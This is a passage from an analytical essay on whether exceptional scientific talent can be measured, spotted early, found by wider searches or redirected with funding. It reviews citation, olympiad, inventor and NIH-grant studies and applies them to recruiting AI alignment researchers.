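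Citations can also exaggerate small differences. Once a paper becomes the standard one to cite, it gains further citations that a nearly identical paper does not. An author's fame might have the same effect on everything they write. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), Simkin argued that a high Q may reflect skill at marketing more than at producing good work.

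To show how this could happen, Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists who wrote 25 papers each. They first cited one another at random, then copied citations from earlier papers and were more likely to copy those to authors who already had many citations. After 20 rounds, meant to represent ten years, more than half of the simulations contained at least one scientist with three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. Pure chance would produce this only 0.2 percent of the time. The results closely resembled the real data, so those data alone cannot show that Q is talent. They also do not show that fame explains everything, since a model with real differences in talent fits them too.

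Simkin also checked a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists for winners of mathematics prizes. It contained only 22 of 60 Fields medalists and 6 of 22 Abel Prize winners. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was missing. But fewer than 1 percent of mathematicians made the list, so Abel laureates were still almost 30 times as likely as other mathematicians to appear on it. Citations do reflect something that prize committees value, but a recruiter relying on them would miss most of the people Colbourn had in mind.

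Citations may be an even worse guide to originality. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that a researcher's most innovative work tends to come earlier in a career than chance would predict, which is not true of their most-cited work. The paper concluded that innovation and impact are separate. This distinction matters to anyone who thinks alignment lacks new ideas.

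A fixed personal trait and a compounding early advantage should leave different traces. A trait would make even the first and last works of a career resemble each other in impact. An advantage that fades would make neighboring works more alike than distant ones. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, used this difference to study programmers who publish packages, reusable pieces of code on which other software can depend. They counted how many other packages came to depend on each programmer's work, directly or through one intermediary. They then modeled the correlation r between works k steps apart as

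r(k) = A + Bρ^k

where A is the lasting part, B is the size of the temporary part and ρ, a number below 1, determines how quickly it fades.

Ibrahim and Zaki's main analysis covered about 14,000 careers in each half of the sample. The timing of a programmer's biggest success was close to random, as in physics. Lasting differences between programmers accounted for about a quarter of the variation in impact, but only a fifth of the correlation between neighboring works. The rest of that correlation looked like momentum, though some of it may have come from a gap in the data between 2020 and 2022, which they filled by interpolation. When they left out the affected measurements, lasting differences accounted for about a third of the correlation in one half of the sample and all of it in the other. They concluded that lasting differences are real but their share remains unsettled. These differences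 could also include how visible a programmer is on the platform.

In *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra applied the Q-factor model to 28 creative fields, from hip-hop to zoology. Luck varied slightly more than Q in every field. In the sciences, luck's share of the variation ranged from 52 percent in theoretical computer science to 56 percent in space science and astronomy. The personal share is therefore nearly half in this larger dataset, compared with 18 percent among the long-serving physicists. Much of the case for stars depends on this share, and the estimates of it vary widely.

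Some researchers also doubt that Q is constant. A scientist's best papers tend to appear close together, a finding that *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) replicated. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) offers a model in which impact rises for a limited period. This model reproduces the same differences between scientists as the Q-factor model, so a scientist's high average might come from one very good period that has already ended.

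Working conditions also seem to matter. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics for the five years before and after they received tenure, a permanent position usually granted after several years of probation. Their most-cited paper tended to come before tenure, while its timing was random in comparison groups of researchers outside the tenure system. After tenure, the academics took up more novel and risky work but produced fewer highly cited papers. Colbourn's fellowship, with no supervision and no duty to publish, would resemble life after tenure. It might suit someone looking for an unconventional idea, but the fellows would probably not match the citation records that got them invited.

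### What do stars do for their colleagues?

A star's own papers could understate their value if the star also improved other people's work. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) measured this effect by studying the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The coauthors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent after the deaths and did not recover. The study used unexpected deaths because they remove stars for reasons unrelated to the coauthors' abilities. Comparing researchers with and without a famous collaborator would be misleading, because stars can choose talented collaborators.

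Azoulay and colleagues had lowered their estimate of the decline as their work progressed. In a 2007 draft, which covered 137 stars, they estimated a decline of 8 to 18 percent. In a December 2008 version, which covered 161 stars, they estimated 5 to 10 percent.

A small percentage loss can add up when a star has many coauthors. MIT News reported on a panel of 8,220 coauthors, which would be about 51 for each of the 161 stars in the December 2008 version. If all of them lost 5 to 10 percent of their output, the total loss per star would equal the work of about three to five typical coauthors. This is only a rough guide to what hiring a star would add, because coauthors may keep much of what they learned from a star who has died, while new colleagues would start without that knowledge.

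Output fell most among coauthors whose research overlapped most with the star's. Sharing a field mattered more than working in the same place or being socially close. Colbourn's plan to let fellows work from home might therefore be less of a drawback than it seems. But an eminent mathematician who pursued a wholly separate approach would probably do little for the researchers already in alignment. The same is probably true of the physicists Wentworth plans to keep apart from the field.

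Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl studied the opposite event, a star's arrival, using several decades of records from evolutionary biology departments. They found no overall gain in productivity among the scientists already there, as those working on related topics became more productive and others became less so. The main benefit came later, when the department attracted better recruits, especially if it had been in the middle of the rankings.

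This is the evidence most favorable to hiring famous researchers, because it suggests that a star can be worth hiring for the people who follow. But alignment fellowships already turn away most applicants, so a star would help in this way only by attracting better people than those who now apply. One department's gain may also be another's loss. The field would benefit if a star drew physicists into alignment, but not if the star only drew alignment researchers from one organization to another.

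### Evidence from alignment research

Much less is known about how much alignment researchers differ in what they achieve. The Q-factor method needs about 20 papers to estimate a person's Q to within 10 percent, and few people in alignment have published that many. According to the earlier estimates, technical staff at AI safety organizations roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least half of them have worked at these organizations for about three years or less.

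Even if alignment researchers had longer careers, their citations would be hard to interpret. A technique that makes chatbots more useful will attract citations from people who build chatbots, whether or not it would keep a superhuman system under control. Work that appears only on a forum may attract hardly any. Researchers at companies sometimes cannot publish at all.

Employers see more of what individuals contribute, but their public statements are mostly about whom they want to hire. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* reports demand for experienced experimenters, but a funder cannot infer from that demand whether the best experimenter achieves twice as much as an average one or 50 times as much. The fellowships' low acceptance rates reflect how many people apply. They could be evidence of differences in ability only if someone followed the later work of rejected applicants as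 well as accepted ones.

Some prominent researchers hold opinions that imply enormous differences in how much researchers achieve. Yudkowsky expects most additional spending to produce noise, and Wentworth thinks the field largely rewards people for choosing easy problems. If either is right, a handful of people account for nearly all the real progress, and alignment looks more like startups than physics. But these opinions depend on which problems Yudkowsky and Wentworth think matter. Someone who regards alignment as ordinary experimental science would say that Wentworth's Bob, rather than Alice, is making progress.

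A better survey would ask researchers from rival schools of thought to divide the credit for the field's progress among named people. If the same few names topped every list, that would be the first good evidence that alignment has the kind of exceptional researchers recruiters hope to find. But the results would mostly reflect loyalty to a school if each one credited only its own members.

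## Can exceptional research ability be identified in advance?

Funders have to choose researchers before the work is done, so they can only use differences that are already visible, such as test scores, medals or publications.

Suppose that a test score correlates r with the logarithm of later output. If r is 0, the scores tell the funder nothing, and if r is 1, they rank everyone perfectly. When scores follow a bell curve and output is lognormal, the top scorers go on to produce this share of the total:

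share = Φ(rσ − z)

This is the earlier formula for the top share with σ, which measures how unequal output is, multiplied by r. Weighting people by their output shifts the bell curve of test scores only r times as far as the curve of output.

If σ is 1.5, the most productive 1 percent of people produce about 20 percent of all output, while the 1 percent who score highest on a test with an r of 0.5 produce about 6 percent. These high scorers still average six times as much output as everyone else in the field, so the test is well worth using, but most of them are not among the most productive 1 percent.

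The same thing happens with individuals. *Why the tails come apart* gives the example of the many thousands of American men who are taller than the average NBA player but do not play in the NBA. If the correlation between score and output is 0.5, someone whose score is exactly one in 10,000 will typically rank around the 97th percentile in output. The chance that this person's output also reaches the one-in-10,000 level is about 1.6 percent, which is 160 times better than picking a name at random. A funder would still have to hire 43 such people for an even chance of getting one with output at that level.

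80,000 Hours suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in a field like science could increase someone's expected output several-fold. If output is lognormally distributed with a σ of 1.5, someone at the 95th percentile of output produces 3.3 times as much as someone at the 80th. But if a test has a correlation of 0.5 with log output, someone at the 95th percentile on the test has an expected output only 1.8 times that of someone at the 80th.

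Colbourn's candidates have long records, which are more informative than any test. In the Q-factor model, the average log impact of a physicist's last 20 papers would correlate about 0.82 with that of the next 20. The correlation with the log impact of the next paper alone would be only about 0.39. A funder can therefore know much more about an established scientist than about a promising student, if the scientist keeps doing the same kind of work.

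### Precocious children and olympiad contestants

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam, because very bright and extraordinary children both get nearly everything right on ordinary school tests. In 2013 Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed up 320 participants who had scored in the top one in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before they turned 13. By the age of 38, 44 percent held doctorates, compared with about 2 percent of Americans. Even within the top 1 percent, higher scorers earned more doctorates and patents than lower scorers. This is encouraging for advocates of enhancement, since it means that extra ability kept helping well beyond the level of an ordinary scientist. But earning a doctorate is much easier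 than solving a problem that a whole field has failed to solve.

The International Mathematical Olympiad provides more direct evidence about research. Each year it sets six hard problems for teams of high-school students. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 through records of mathematics doctorates, publications and honors. The study included contestants who never did any research, so it avoided looking only at people who had already succeeded.

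The contestants averaged 16 points out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. After controlling for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each additional point was associated with 2.6 percent more publications, 4.3 percent more citations and a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate. A difference of one standard deviation was therefore associated with about a third more publications and 60 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easy ones.

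Olympiad results best predicted the rarest honors. Gold medalists were about 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments. This ratio is imprecise because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants had won the medal. The medal also favors people who develop early, because mathematicians cannot win it after about age 40.

Other prizes show a similar pattern. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, matched contestants from five science olympiads against the winners of 126 major awards in science, mathematics and engineering between 2010 and 2023. One in 56 gold medalists from the mathematics olympiad had won one of these awards, compared with one in 862 undergraduates from Caltech, the best university in the comparison. Mathematics contestants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than contestants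 from the informatics or physics olympiads won in any field. That matters for alignment, which needs people who can do well outside the subject they first excelled in.

The olympiad awards about 50 gold medals a year, so each year's list contains roughly one future winner of a major prize, but nobody can tell in advance which one. The list also misses most winners, since olympiad contestants won only 5 percent of all the awards and about 13 percent of those in mathematics. However, the competitions were much smaller when many of today's prizewinners were in school. Two of the four 2026 Fields medalists had won olympiad gold, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026).

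Contestants from low-income countries later published 34 percent less than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56 percent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule could not tell how much of the gap came from worse universities, a need for better-paid work, or less interest in mathematics for its own sake. If unequal opportunity explains much of the gap, a recruiter who compares publication lists will underrate people from poor countries.

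Recruiters can use olympiad scores without knowing why they predict success, but the case for enhancement depends on the reason, because raising people's ability would help only if ability caused the success. Agarwal and Gaule define talent as problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, whether innate or acquired through practice. Winning a medal may also create opportunities. Agarwal and Gaule also point out that olympiad problems have known solutions and short deadlines, while research includes forming concepts and choosing hypotheses. Alignment probably requires more of this conceptual work than most of mathematics does.

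### Do young stars become adult stars?

In December 2025, *Science* published a review by Güllich, Barth and colleagues that seemed to undermine any search for young talent. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* combined 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who had reached international level in fields such as sport, science, chess and classical music, and concluded that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are largely different people. Among athletes, 82 percent of international juniors did not compete internationally as seniors, and 72 percent of international seniors had not done so as juniors. By the researchers' measure, the two groups were nearly 90 percent different. The figure was about the same when they compared the world's top ten chess players under 14 with the top ten adults.

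Güllich and colleagues also found that the very best adults had often started more slowly than their nearest rivals. The early work of 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry ranked lower in citations than that of 1,595 nominees who never won. German laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students than winners of the country's highest science award, and took longer to become full professors. Laureates had also studied or worked in more fields. They therefore advise elite programs to look for young people who were above average early on and had seriously practiced several disciplines, rather than selecting by top early performance.

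The 90 percent figure is less damaging than it sounds. It is the share of people across the two groups who belong to only one of them. If half the members of each group also belonged to the other, the groups would still count as 67 percent different. The figure rises further when the groups differ in size. Güllich and colleagues compared children in the top 1 percent of cognitive ability, using 2,329 participants in the precocious youth study, with adults in the top 5 percent of earners, and found the groups 99 percent different. Even if every gifted child had become a top earner, the groups would have been 80 percent different, because the top 5 percent contains five times as many people as the top 1 percent. Salary is also a poor measure of research ability, since many excellent scientists earn much less than bankers.

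The finding about slow starters drew a different objection. The Marginal Revolution post *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the review was "conditioning on a collider" and mentioned how well short players do in the NBA. A collider is something influenced by two separate causes. Reaching the NBA is an example, because height and skill both help, so the short men who get there must be unusually skilled. Among NBA players, height may therefore appear useless or even harmful, although being tall greatly improves the chance of becoming one.

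In a reply that appears in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), Michel Nivard argued that the negative relationship among elite performers resulted mechanically from selecting them. A reader of the newsletter The Common Reader called the review a textbook case of the same mistake. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports both criticisms with simulations and with records from chess and athletics. Selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor's correlation with performance, and the size of the effect depends on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

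Güllich and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that statistical artifacts such as a restricted range of ability could not explain why the relationship changes direction. They are right in the simplest case, where researchers keep only the best adults and everything follows bell curves, because the relationship then shrinks but stays positive. But it can turn negative if early success also affects who enters the sample, as it would if an early reputation made a Nobel nomination more likely. The critics have shown that selection could produce the pattern, but not that it explains all of it.

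Recruiters don't need to resolve this dispute, because the findings would not justify avoiding early stars even if they were entirely correct. The following example, which uses an invented population of a million young people, shows why.

| | Early stars | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of young people | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Later reach national class only | 1,000 (10%) | 1,980 (0.2%) |
| Later reach world class | 100 (1%) | 990 (0.1%) |

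Only 9 percent of the world-class adults had been early stars, compared with 34 percent of the national-class adults. Even so, an early star was ten times as likely as anyone else to become world class. The real advantage in sport may be larger, since Güllich and colleagues report that reaching an international junior championship multiplied the odds of reaching a senior one by about 49.

Someone with 100 places to fill should therefore still prefer early stars, unless better information is available, but finding most of the future world-class performers would require a much wider search. The review lists Terence Tao among the prodigies who stayed at the top. His case is rare, but that is a poor reason not to look for others like him.

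The finding about breadth may be more useful for alignment. If varied experience helps scientists, that supports Wentworth's preference for people with broad training. But the evidence compares laureates with other eminent scientists, so it has the same selection problem.

### Why a good test can look useless

Selection usually misleads people by hiding a relationship rather than reversing it. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes a long argument over whether cognitive ability matters for expertise. Some psychologists found little relationship between ability and skill among experts and concluded that ability plays no role. Their critics replied that studies of experts leave out most of the population, and with it most of the variation in ability, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

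Selecting applicants by a test weakens the correlation between scores and later output among those admitted, and the effect is large for a program as selective as the alignment fellowships. Suppose a fellowship admits the top 3 percent of applicants on a test that correlates 0.5 with later output. The scores of those admitted are so similar that the correlation among them falls to about 0.2. The program would need to follow about 190 fellows to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, compared with fewer than 30 for a correlation of 0.5. A director who followed 50 fellows might well find no clear relationship and drop the test, which would lower the quality of new fellows.

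Researchers can also overcorrect for range restriction. For decades, employers relied on estimates that made work samples (in which applicants do part of the job) and tests of general cognitive ability look like excellent predictors. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues showed that earlier researchers had often adjusted their results upward for restriction that was mostly absent, because many of the original studies had tested existing employees who weren't hired based on the test in question. The next table gives the older and newer correlations with job performance. The last column applies the formula for selection by an imperfect test to the newer values, for a field where σ is 1.5.

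| Method | Older correlation | Revised correlation | Output of the top 1% by this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 4.5% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 3.4% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 3.1% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2.1% |

A structured interview asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers by fixed rules. It now ranks first among selection methods, while an unstructured interview, which is an ordinary conversation, does little better than choosing at random. Colbourn's two-week retreat, with its seminars and dinners, could easily become a long unstructured interview if nobody planned how to assess the guests.

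These correlations mostly come from studies of ordinary jobs that used supervisors' ratings to measure performance, and research performance may be harder to predict. Combining methods helps when they measure different things. If interview and work sample scores were uncorrelated, using both would give a correlation of about 0.53 with job performance and raise the top group's share to 6.3 percent. In practice the two overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

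### Choosing alignment researchers

Training programs such as MATS typically select people through written applications, technical tests or short research tasks, and interviews, with mentors heavily influencing the choice. Employers can add a work trial, in which candidates do paid, realistic work before the final decision. At a salary of $100,000 a year, a two-week trial costs about $3,800 per candidate in pay. Trying out 50 candidates would cost $190,000, nearly two years of one researcher's salary. If each candidate needed only one day of supervision, the trials would also take 50 days of a senior researcher's time, which may be harder to replace than the money.

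Whether the trials are worth their cost depends on how much alignment researchers differ in output. Suppose the trials raised the correlation between candidates' ratings and their later output from 0.3 to 0.5, and the employer hired the highest-rated of 50 candidates. With a σ of 1.5, the expected output of that hire would rise from 2.5 to about 4.4 times the average candidate's. If an average candidate's work is worth an average salary, the trials would pay for themselves in about a year. With a σ of 0.5, expected output would rise only from 1.4 to 1.7 times the average, and recovering the cost would take nearly six years. Nobody has measured σ for alignment researchers, so it is unclear which calculation is closer to the truth.

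Work trials also favor people who can take two weeks off. A recent graduate usually can, but a professor in the middle of a semester or an engineer with a demanding employer may not be able to. Eminent scientists might find the request insulting, so a funder would have to judge them by their records and conversations. The most expensive candidates would then get the weakest kind of interview, unless the funder was willing to ask them the same scored questions as everyone else.

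Alignment has no public counterpart to the olympiad research that compares every applicant's score with their later work. A training program could produce one cheaply by keeping all applicants' scores and checking some years later what each had published, including those it rejected. Rejected applicants miss the training, so a fair comparison would also require admitting a few people by lottery from just below the cutoff. With data on several hundred applicants, range restriction would no longer hide a useful test.

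Such a study would still need a measure of good research. Prizes and citations served that purpose for the olympiads, but the rival schools of alignment research don't agree on one. A mentor who thinks that progress will come from experiments on current models will favor quick, careful programmers and later judge them by their experiments, so the mentor's choices will look very accurate. A theorist who considers those experiments irrelevant could conclude that the mentor had selected for the wrong thing.

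A hypothetical test shows how much this disagreement could matter. Suppose the test correlates 0.5 with output as experimentalists judge it, and theorists' judgments correlate only 0.2 with the experimentalists'. If the test predicts theorists' judgments only to the extent that they agree with the experimentalists', it correlates 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, with output as theorists judge it. With a σ of 1.5, the top 1 percent on the test would produce 6 percent of the field's progress as experimentalists judge it, but 1.5 percent as theorists do. If the theorists were right, the funder would have paid for a careful search that did little better than choosing people at random.

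Some abilities are useful to both schools, such as learning new mathematics quickly, writing clearly and noticing errors in one's own argument. Work samples and past records can reveal these abilities, but they reveal much less about whether someone will choose the right problem, because the graders disagree about which problems are right. This practical difficulty also underlies Yudkowsky's objection to hiring people for achievements that outsiders can easily recognize. A funder who cannot tell which school is correct could give each a share of the places and let it fill them by its own standards. Some of the money would almost certainly go to people working on the wrong problems, but a single mistaken panel could not misdirect all of it.

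## How much exceptional talent is never found?

Funders can only rank people who apply or compete, and many able people never do either. If there are enough of them, funders could find exceptional researchers by searching more widely, without paying famous ones to change fields or waiting for enhanced children to grow up.

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that such people exist. It links US patents to federal tax records, covering about 1.2 million inventors. The tax records also show who children's parents were and how much they earned. For children who had attended public school in New York City, the paper adds test scores from third grade, when pupils are about eight.

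According to slides published by Brookings (2017), 8.3 of every 1,000 children from the richest 1 percent of families became inventors, compared with 0.84 of every 1,000 from families with below-median incomes. The researchers considered three explanations: poorer children might have less ability, they might prefer other occupations (for instance, to avoid risk), or they might have the same talent and preferences but lack money or contact with inventors.

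Ability explains part of the gap. Differences in third-grade mathematics scores accounted for about a third of it, and differences in eighth-grade scores for about half, as poorer children fell steadily behind. But low-income children in the top 5 percent in third-grade mathematics were no more likely to become inventors than affluent children with below-average scores, according to a summary by Opportunity Insights, Chetty's research group. A high score is partly luck, and luck tends to account for more of it in a group with a lower average, so children with equal scores may differ in ability. But it would take a great deal of luck to explain a difference that large.

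The researchers also had more direct evidence that surroundings matter. Children whose families moved to areas with many inventors while they were young were more likely to become inventors themselves, and they tended to patent in the same technologies as the inventors around them. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular technology if they grew up near women who did, but growing up near male inventors had no such effect. Better schools would probably have helped girls and boys in all technologies, so the researchers think role models or personal contacts are the more likely cause. At the most inventive colleges, such as MIT and Caltech, students from poor and rich families later patented at similar rates. This suggests that most of the loss happens before college, though poor students who get into MIT may be unusually determined.

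If alignment works the same way, general scholarships would mostly produce more researchers in the fields students already see around them, so someone would also have to introduce able students to alignment.

The forum post *The Next Einstein Could Be From Anywhere* reports researchers' estimate that the United States might produce four times as much innovation if inventors were as common among women, minorities and people who grew up poor as among men from well-off families. That figure assumes that everyone would want to invent as often as well-off men do, so it is an upper limit on what removing barriers could achieve, and no search program could come close to it. Mother Jones accepted the phrase "lost Einsteins" for girls, many of whom have high scores, but found the evidence less clear for poor children and children of color.

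The study provides little evidence about the very top of the range, because most inventors are not that exceptional. It found that poor children were just as underrepresented among inventors whose patents ranked in the top 5 percent by citations. But at the rates above, about one in 2,400 children from the richest families would join that group, while Colbourn wanted people at the one-in-a-million level. An ordinary third-grade test is too easy to distinguish such children from other high scorers, which is also why Stanley had to give 12-year-olds a college entrance exam.

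### Olympiad medalists who move abroad

Olympiad contestants are closer to the level that recruiters want, and poverty seems to hold them back less. Agarwal and Gaule found a gap in later output between contestants from rich and poor countries, but it is far smaller than the tenfold difference among American children. They calculate that if contestants from low- and middle-income countries produced as much as equally talented contestants from rich ones, the whole group would produce 10 percent more publications and receive 17 percent more citations. They consider this a lower bound on the effect of being born in a poor country, because anyone who reaches the olympiad has already overcome many obstacles.

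A later study, *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021), suggests that moving abroad makes a much larger difference. It followed 2,200 medalists who competed between 1981 and 2000, and measured their productivity by citations to their mathematics papers and invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Among medalists from the same country and year of competition who had earned the same score, those who had moved to the United States were four to six times as productive as those who had stayed at home, and those who had moved to Britain were more than twice as productive.

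These multiples probably exaggerate the benefit of moving. The researchers counted people as migrants if they were working abroad in 2016, when the youngest were in their thirties. Some migrants must have received American job offers because their research was already going well. The researchers also located only 55 percent of the medalists and assumed the rest still lived in their home countries. Active mathematicians are easy to find online, so many of the missing medalists had probably left research. Counting them as stayers lowers the stayers' average. Two teenagers with the same score may also differ in how much they want to be mathematicians, and the keener one is more likely to go abroad to study.

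Agarwal and colleagues surveyed 610 olympiad participants, most of them recent, about where they had applied to university and why. Among those from developing countries, 66 percent dreamed of studying in the United States but only 25 percent did. The researchers also asked participants to choose between hypothetical offers, such as Stanford without funding or New York University with it, to measure how much money mattered. They concluded that cost is a major barrier and that removing that barrier for the most talented could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42 percent.

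Such an estimate depends heavily on how much of the migrants' advantage comes from moving. Suppose that half of a group of contestants come from developing countries, that the share of them who study in the United States rises from 25 to 66 percent, and that everyone who does not move is equally productive. The group's total output rises by about 45 percent if moving makes a person four times as productive, but by only about 10 percent if it makes them 1.5 times as productive. Both figures assume that American universities would admit everyone who wanted to come.

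The universities would also need to add places. Agarwal and Gaule point out that talented newcomers can push out local mathematicians when graduate schools or faculties have few places, as happened in the United States when Russian mathematicians arrived after the Soviet Union collapsed. If a funded student displaces someone slightly less able, the world gains only the difference between them.

### Programs that look for talented young people

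The Atlas Fellowship tried to find exceptional teenagers and interest them in large problems, including the risks from AI. By July 2022 it had received $5 million from Open Philanthropy and $5 million from FTX's charitable fund, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page. Open Philanthropy later added $1.8 million. In 2022 Atlas brought 111 fellows from 18 countries to California for 11-day summer programs. It initially advertised $50,000 scholarships, and a critical forum post, *Atlas Fellowship*, put the total cost of the prizes at $6.74 million. In 2023 Atlas offered each fellow $10,000.

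Atlas closed in November 2023. In the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), a co-founder wrote that he had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but funding for such programs had changed and was unlikely to support that scale. He also wrote that the program had helped fellows pursue ambitious projects less than he had hoped, and that he and other staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves. The letter mentions a thorough evaluation but gives no results from it. One fellow credited Atlas with inspiring him to help write a proposal for an international agency to verify what AI developers are doing.

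This is weak evidence against searching for talent. The fellows were 13 to 19 years old when Atlas chose them, so those from 2022 are now about 17 to 23, and few could have done serious research before the program closed. It is also unclear how many of them Atlas discovered. Atlas looked for signs of ability that selective universities also look for, such as olympiad medals and SAT scores of at least 1500, although it encouraged students without such credentials to try its puzzles. The launch announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, said that much of the world's talent was busy rowing to get into Harvard. Such students may need a better goal, but teachers and universities already know about them.

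Other programs reach different groups. SPARC, an American summer camp, and its European counterpart, ESPR, teach reasoning and related subjects to mathematically talented teenagers. Emergent Ventures, which the economist Tyler Cowen runs, gives grants to promising people, with separate programs for India and Africa. ML4Good teaches short AI safety courses, some of them in Latin America. All of these programs should be judged by how many participants go on to do good research that they would not have done otherwise. Talented people often succeed without help, so lists of successful alumni cannot show this number, but an admissions lottery, like the one that would help test the alignment fellowships, could.

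### How long it takes

A 22-year-old with a strong mathematics degree who has never heard of alignment could start research within one to three years, after a course and a training fellowship. A 17-year-old olympiad contestant would usually need a degree first, so starting would take five to seven years. A 12-year-old would need about ten years, roughly half the time an enhanced child born today would need. Becoming a fully independent researcher takes longer. Of the olympiad contestants who earned mathematics doctorates, 90 percent did so within 13 years of their last competition, most of them by their early thirties.

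A search can do the least for the people who could start soonest. Bell, Chetty and colleagues found that poor children fall further behind between third and eighth grade, and by 22 some of what they lost may be impossible to recover. Someone who was a brilliant child but left school at 11 lacks the education to be a brilliant mathematician. A funder who expects advanced AI within five years can therefore only look for people who are already well educated, which makes the search a form of recruitment. A funder who expects to have 20 years could start with children and recover more of the lost talent.

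### Can search replace enhancement?

Talent can go to waste even in rich countries, at least below the very top, as the large gap between rich and poor American children shows. These countries may already find most of the boys who are ablest at mathematics, which would leave less to gain from searching for them, because their schools test nearly everyone and their universities compete for the best. But women made up only 10 percent of the contestants at the 2018 olympiad. Whatever the reasons, it would be surprising if none of the missing girls had the ability to compete.

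High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's population but win 64 percent of olympiad gold medals, as Agarwal and Gaule report. Per person, that is about ten times the rate elsewhere. This gap is a poor measure of how much talent other countries miss, because each country can send only six contestants. China has the same number of places as Estonia, and a Chinese student who narrowly misses the team has still been discovered. However, when Agarwal and Gaule wrote in 2020, Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had never sent a team.

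Suppose that exceptional ability is equally common everywhere and that rich countries find all of theirs. If other countries find none of theirs, a perfect worldwide search would multiply the number of known exceptional people by 6.7. If they find half, it would multiply the number by 1.7. Real searches are far from perfect, so doubling the number would be impressive.

It might not be especially cheap either. Suppose four years at a leading American university cost $300,000, and paying for them completely closed the gap between a contestant from a low-income country and an equally talented one from a rich country. That gap is 34 percent of a rich-country contestant's publications or 56 percent of their citations. Each additional career's worth of research would then cost about $880,000 measured by publications, or $540,000 by citations. This is a good price for mathematics, but if only one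 student in ten chose alignment, an additional alignment career would cost $5 million to $9 million. Colbourn's fellowship would cost about that much per person per year.

Searching among graduates could be much cheaper. If a short course costs $3,000 per participant and leads one in 50 into an alignment career they would otherwise have missed, each such career costs $150,000 before salary. Organizers could find out within about three years whether one in 50 is realistic by running courses in countries with good universities but few alignment researchers. Most of the people they found would probably be good rather than extraordinary, but so were most olympiad contestants, and a few of those later won Fields Medals.

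A search can increase the number of people at existing levels of ability, as modest enhancement would. It cannot replace strong enhancement, because even a perfect search could find no one more able than von Neumann.

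## Can money change what leading scientists work on?

Yudkowsky's advisers and Colbourn disagreed about whether pay could persuade the right person to change topic, and neither had measured how much money it would take. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from biomedical research. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a slightly different subject.

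### The price of a new topic

The NIH lets scientists propose almost any topic for its ordinary grants. It also issues requests for applications, or RFAs, each of which sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children. Scientists who dislike the topic can compete for an ordinary grant instead. By looking at who applied to which RFA, Myers could infer how much more money it took to attract scientists to topics further from their previous work.

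He measured distance by comparing the text of each RFA with the scientist's earlier publications. The algorithm he used, which the National Library of Medicine also runs, scores two documents a and b by adding up the topics they share:

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j,a) × w(j,b), where w(j,x) = λ(j,x) × √(1/f(j))

The sum runs over every topic j. The weight λ(j,x) increases the more often document x mentions the topic, and f(j) is how common the topic is across the literature. Two papers that both discuss a rare monkey virus therefore score much higher than two that both mention blood.

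With these scores Myers modeled more than 20 million pairs of scientists and RFAs. On average, a scientist applied to about one RFA in 1,800. In simplified form, his model is

chance of applying = a + bS + cP + dN

where S is similarity, P is the money available and N is the number of rivals the scientist expects. If S falls by one unit, P has to rise by b/c to keep the scientist equally likely to apply. Rivals have to be in the model because a large pot attracts a crowd, and the crowd puts people off. To estimate N, Myers predicted everyone's chance of applying to an RFA and added up the results. When he left rivals out, the apparent effect of money fell by more than 40 percent.

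Even with rivals included, similarity mattered much more than money. In Myers's robustness tests, one standard deviation of similarity changed the chance of applying roughly three to six times as much as one standard deviation of money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. An RFA mostly attracts people who already work close to its topic.

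In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) gives an elasticity of about 0.1, so a 10 percent increase in expected funding makes up for only about a 1 percent change in similarity.

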